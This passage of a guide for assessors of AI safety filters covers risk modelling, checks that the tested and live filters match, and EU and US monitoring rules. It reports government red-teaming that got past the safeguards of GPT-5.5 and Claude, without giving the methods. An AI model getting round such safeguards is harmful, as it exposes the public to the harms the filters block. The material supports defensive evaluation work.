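| No assistant | 180 days | 4% | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 days | 40% | 2.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 days | 10% | 0.5 |

In Clymer and colleagues' model, the assistant adds 1.8 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.3 with them. If 20% of people, rather than 10%, would persist for 90 days, the safeguarded assistant would add 0.8. Nobody can measure that share directly, and Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

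The model suits harm that takes weeks of effort. The researchers acknowledge that such a case is difficult to make where a few requests can do significant harm. A single answer that encourages self-harm can do damage at once, so an operator worried about such answers needs to count how many the filter misses rather than measure delay.

The argument also has to hold after launch, when many more people are looking for weaknesses. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing and promises to fix problems within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated what would happen if a method that defeats all the safeguards suddenly appeared. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit.

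An assessor can ask any operator how quickly harm would build up if the filter stopped working. On the invented chatbot, all 1,000 harmful requests a day would get through, or about 42 an hour. The operator would exceed its daily limit of 100 in less than two and a half hours, so a month would be far too long to leave the filter broken.

Much of the evidence in the published example is expert judgment, including that the test requests are representative and that the risk model is cautious. The layout makes this easy to see, so an assessor knows which experts to question. Using cautious assumptions throughout partly remedies this, but the researchers warn that excessive caution could raise false alarms about risk and burden companies needlessly. Because the developer writes its own case, the assessor should also look for evidence against each claim.

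### The tested filter must match the live one

One claim in the example is that the tested safeguards are a conservative proxy for the live ones, meaning that the test doesn't overstate their strength. The developer lists one difference between the two. It repairs newly found weaknesses in the live product every 24 hours, and in the test it also repairs them whenever a tester has gotten answers to three harmful requests.

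More frequent repairs make the tested system stronger, which seems to make the test less conservative. The developer argues that a beginner gains nothing from more than three answers a day, while a professional tester works much faster. If a beginner could use 20 answers in a day, the test would overstate the protection. An assessor should ask any operator for a similar list of differences, with a reason why each one is harmless.

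The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a technique that got past the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every malicious query OpenAI had provided. Its experts needed six hours to develop the technique. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked, as OpenAI confirms in the model's system card (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*).

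OpenAI also reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified serious bypass from separate outside testing campaigns. This is useful evidence, but it covers only known failures, as a regression set does. OpenAI doesn't say whether the launch configuration blocked the institute's technique.

Because of the configuration problem, the institute's result applies to an earlier version, which failed, and the evidence for the launched version comes from OpenAI. This doesn't show that the final safeguards were weak. But a buyer who heard only that a government institute had tested GPT-5.5 could easily assume that the institute had approved the product on sale.

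An assessor can check for a mismatch by sending test items through the live product and comparing the verdicts with the reported ones. Some items should have scored just above or below the threshold in the original test, because their verdicts change first if someone moves the threshold. A random sample is less sensitive to such a change, but it puts an upper limit on the share of all traffic that would get a different verdict. If 300 randomly chosen requests all get the same verdicts as in the test, that limit is about 1%, by the rule of three. On the invented chatbot, that could still be 10,000 requests a day.

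A copy of the settings is weaker evidence than a live check, because an operator could hand over an accurate copy of settings that other settings override. Even if the copy matches how the filter runs, the match lasts only until the next change, so test reports need a date and a version number.

### What government testers found

Some providers let government bodies test their filters directly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

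The testers found a range of weaknesses, some of which let a user get past the filters on many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic patched several of the weaknesses individually. In one case, it restructured the safeguards because a patch would have left related weaknesses open. The testers found some weaknesses before release and others after, so even a thorough test before launch can miss weaknesses.

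The testers had far more access than a customer does. Anthropic gave them early versions of the filters, details of their design and policies, and the filters' scores. It also provided models with no, partial and full safeguards, so the testers could separate the filter's effect from the model's own limits. If the unprotected model can't give a useful answer to a harmful request, it matters less that the filter let the request through. Customers rarely get an unprotected model, but they can ask the provider for results with and without the filter.

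This is Anthropic's own account, and it includes no failure rates or total number of weaknesses. The testers had extra information, so it is also hard to estimate how long an ordinary attacker would have taken to find the same weaknesses.

In voluntary commitments made in June 2026, Anthropic promised the US government access to models and safeguards before broad release, but only for models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to share new safeguards for independent testing after serious bypasses.

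Companies also have no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal uses four criteria: how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Until companies agree on such a scale, an assessor who reads that a product has "no critical bypasses" should ask how the company defines "critical".

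### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses the terms in this field differently. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds a chatbot on a rented model and launches it under its own brand may therefore be the system's legal provider, even if another company made both the model and the filter.

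The Act's main monitoring duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education and access to essential services, and some AI built into regulated products. A chatbot that ranks job applicants could be high-risk, while one that gives a shop's opening hours normally wouldn't be. The two articles below don't mention safety filters, but a filter in a high-risk system affects the performance that companies have to monitor.

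Under Article 72 of the AI Act, a provider must collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*). Some of the data may come from deployers.

**Deployers.** Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*). If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using it. They must report serious incidents immediately. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A customer that deletes its records of Claude conversations after Anthropic's 30 days may therefore need to keep other logs for longer.

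The EU postponed some of these duties in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the postponed dates.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | Model providers | August 2, 2025; for models already on the market then, August 2, 2027 |
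| Article 72, monitoring | Providers of high-risk systems | August 2, 2026, on the Act's wording |
| Article 26, use and monitoring | Deployers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |

It isn't entirely clear when Article 72 starts to apply. The amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 26 and the requirements for high-risk systems, but it didn't postpone Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the monitoring duty as already in force for AI in certain regulated products. But Article 72 requires providers to monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply yet.

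Article 111 limits the duty further. A high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules begin generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The early date may therefore have little practical effect, but a provider would be unwise to rely on that reading before an authority or court confirms it.

The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risks to test those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A provider may use filters to meet these duties, but its tests won't necessarily cover a customer's settings. From December 2, 2026, the Act will also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Operators of image tools will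 probably need filters, among other measures, to comply. The transparency rules that took effect in August 2026 are about informing users and marking AI-generated content, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so they don't require a safety filter.

### State laws in the United States

California's law SB 243, as passed in 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. It doesn't cover bots used only for customer service. Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number doesn't show how many users in danger the system missed.

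California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from the most capable models, including how they use outside parties to assess whether their safeguards work. The law doesn't require an independent audit, so an assessor can't assume that a published framework has had one.

### Guidance without legal force

The EU originally planned a mandatory template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires. Since the July amendment, the European Commission only has to issue guidance with a template, by September 2, 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The plans themselves are still mandatory. Until the template appears, an assessor has to judge each plan on its merits.

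In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It describes problems and sets no requirements, so an operator can't prove anything by claiming to comply with it.

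Its main finding for an assessor is that there is a lack of trusted standards for monitoring. Workshop participants were often unsure what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercially available monitoring tools. Operators therefore have some excuse for using different methods, but they should be able to explain their choice.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, which an assessor can use to look for gaps. For a filter, they lead to these questions:

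- **Functionality:** Does the filter still catch what it should?
- **Operations:** Is it running, and does all the traffic reach it?
- **Human factors:** Do reviewers make good decisions, and can blocked users understand what happened?
- **Security:** Does it withstand deliberate attacks?
- **Compliance:** Does the operator meet its legal duties?
- **Large-scale impacts:** How does filtering affect people across the whole product, including groups it blocks more often?

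The workshops and papers included relatively little about operations and compliance. An operator that follows the research literature could therefore have good accuracy tests but poor outage records.

The report also warns that monitoring can threaten privacy, and privacy law or contracts may prevent an operator from giving its logs to an outsider. In that case, the assessor can choose a random sample of log entries by identification number and watch the operator's authorized staff label them. This prevents the operator from choosing easy examples, though the assessor still has to trust the staff's labels.

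### What to ask for

If an item in the list below is missing, part of the claim about the filter is unsupported, though this doesn't prove that the filter works badly. How much the gap matters depends on the harm a failure could do. A small hobby forum might reasonably have only half of these items. For an agent that can transfer money, the lack of an outage rule alone could be a reason not to buy the filter. The assessor should ask for dated originals, because a summary can combine results from different versions.

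| Ask for | What it should contain | What it means if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | The harms in scope, the stated level and the period | No result can count as a failure |
| The policy | Rules, exceptions and examples | Nobody can say whether a verdict is right |
| The live configuration | Filter version, thresholds, categories and date | The test results may belong to a different setup |
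| Differences between test and live use | Every difference, with a reason why it is harmless | The results need a live check before anyone relies on them |
| Coverage by route | Requests answered and verdicts recorded for each feature | Whole features may have no filter |
| Outage records | Availability, canary tests and the rule for failing open or closed | Failures may have gone unnoticed |
| Tests on the product's own traffic | Detection and false alarm rates by language and feature, with sample sizes and intervals | The accuracy figures may come only from benchmarks |
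| Estimate of misses | A random sample of passed requests and an upper limit | The stated level is unproven, however good the other results are |
| Review records | Alerts received, alerts read and reviewers' accuracy on known items | Harmful requests may get flagged and then ignored |
| Change log | Dates, reasons and regression results for each change | Old test results may no longer apply |
| Independent tests | Who tested which version, with what access, and what failed | All the evidence comes from companies with an interest in the result |
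| Incident records | Reports received, response times and tests of each repair | The operator may not act on outside warnings |
| Legal responsibilities | Each company's role, duties and monitoring plan | Each company may assume that another is responsible |
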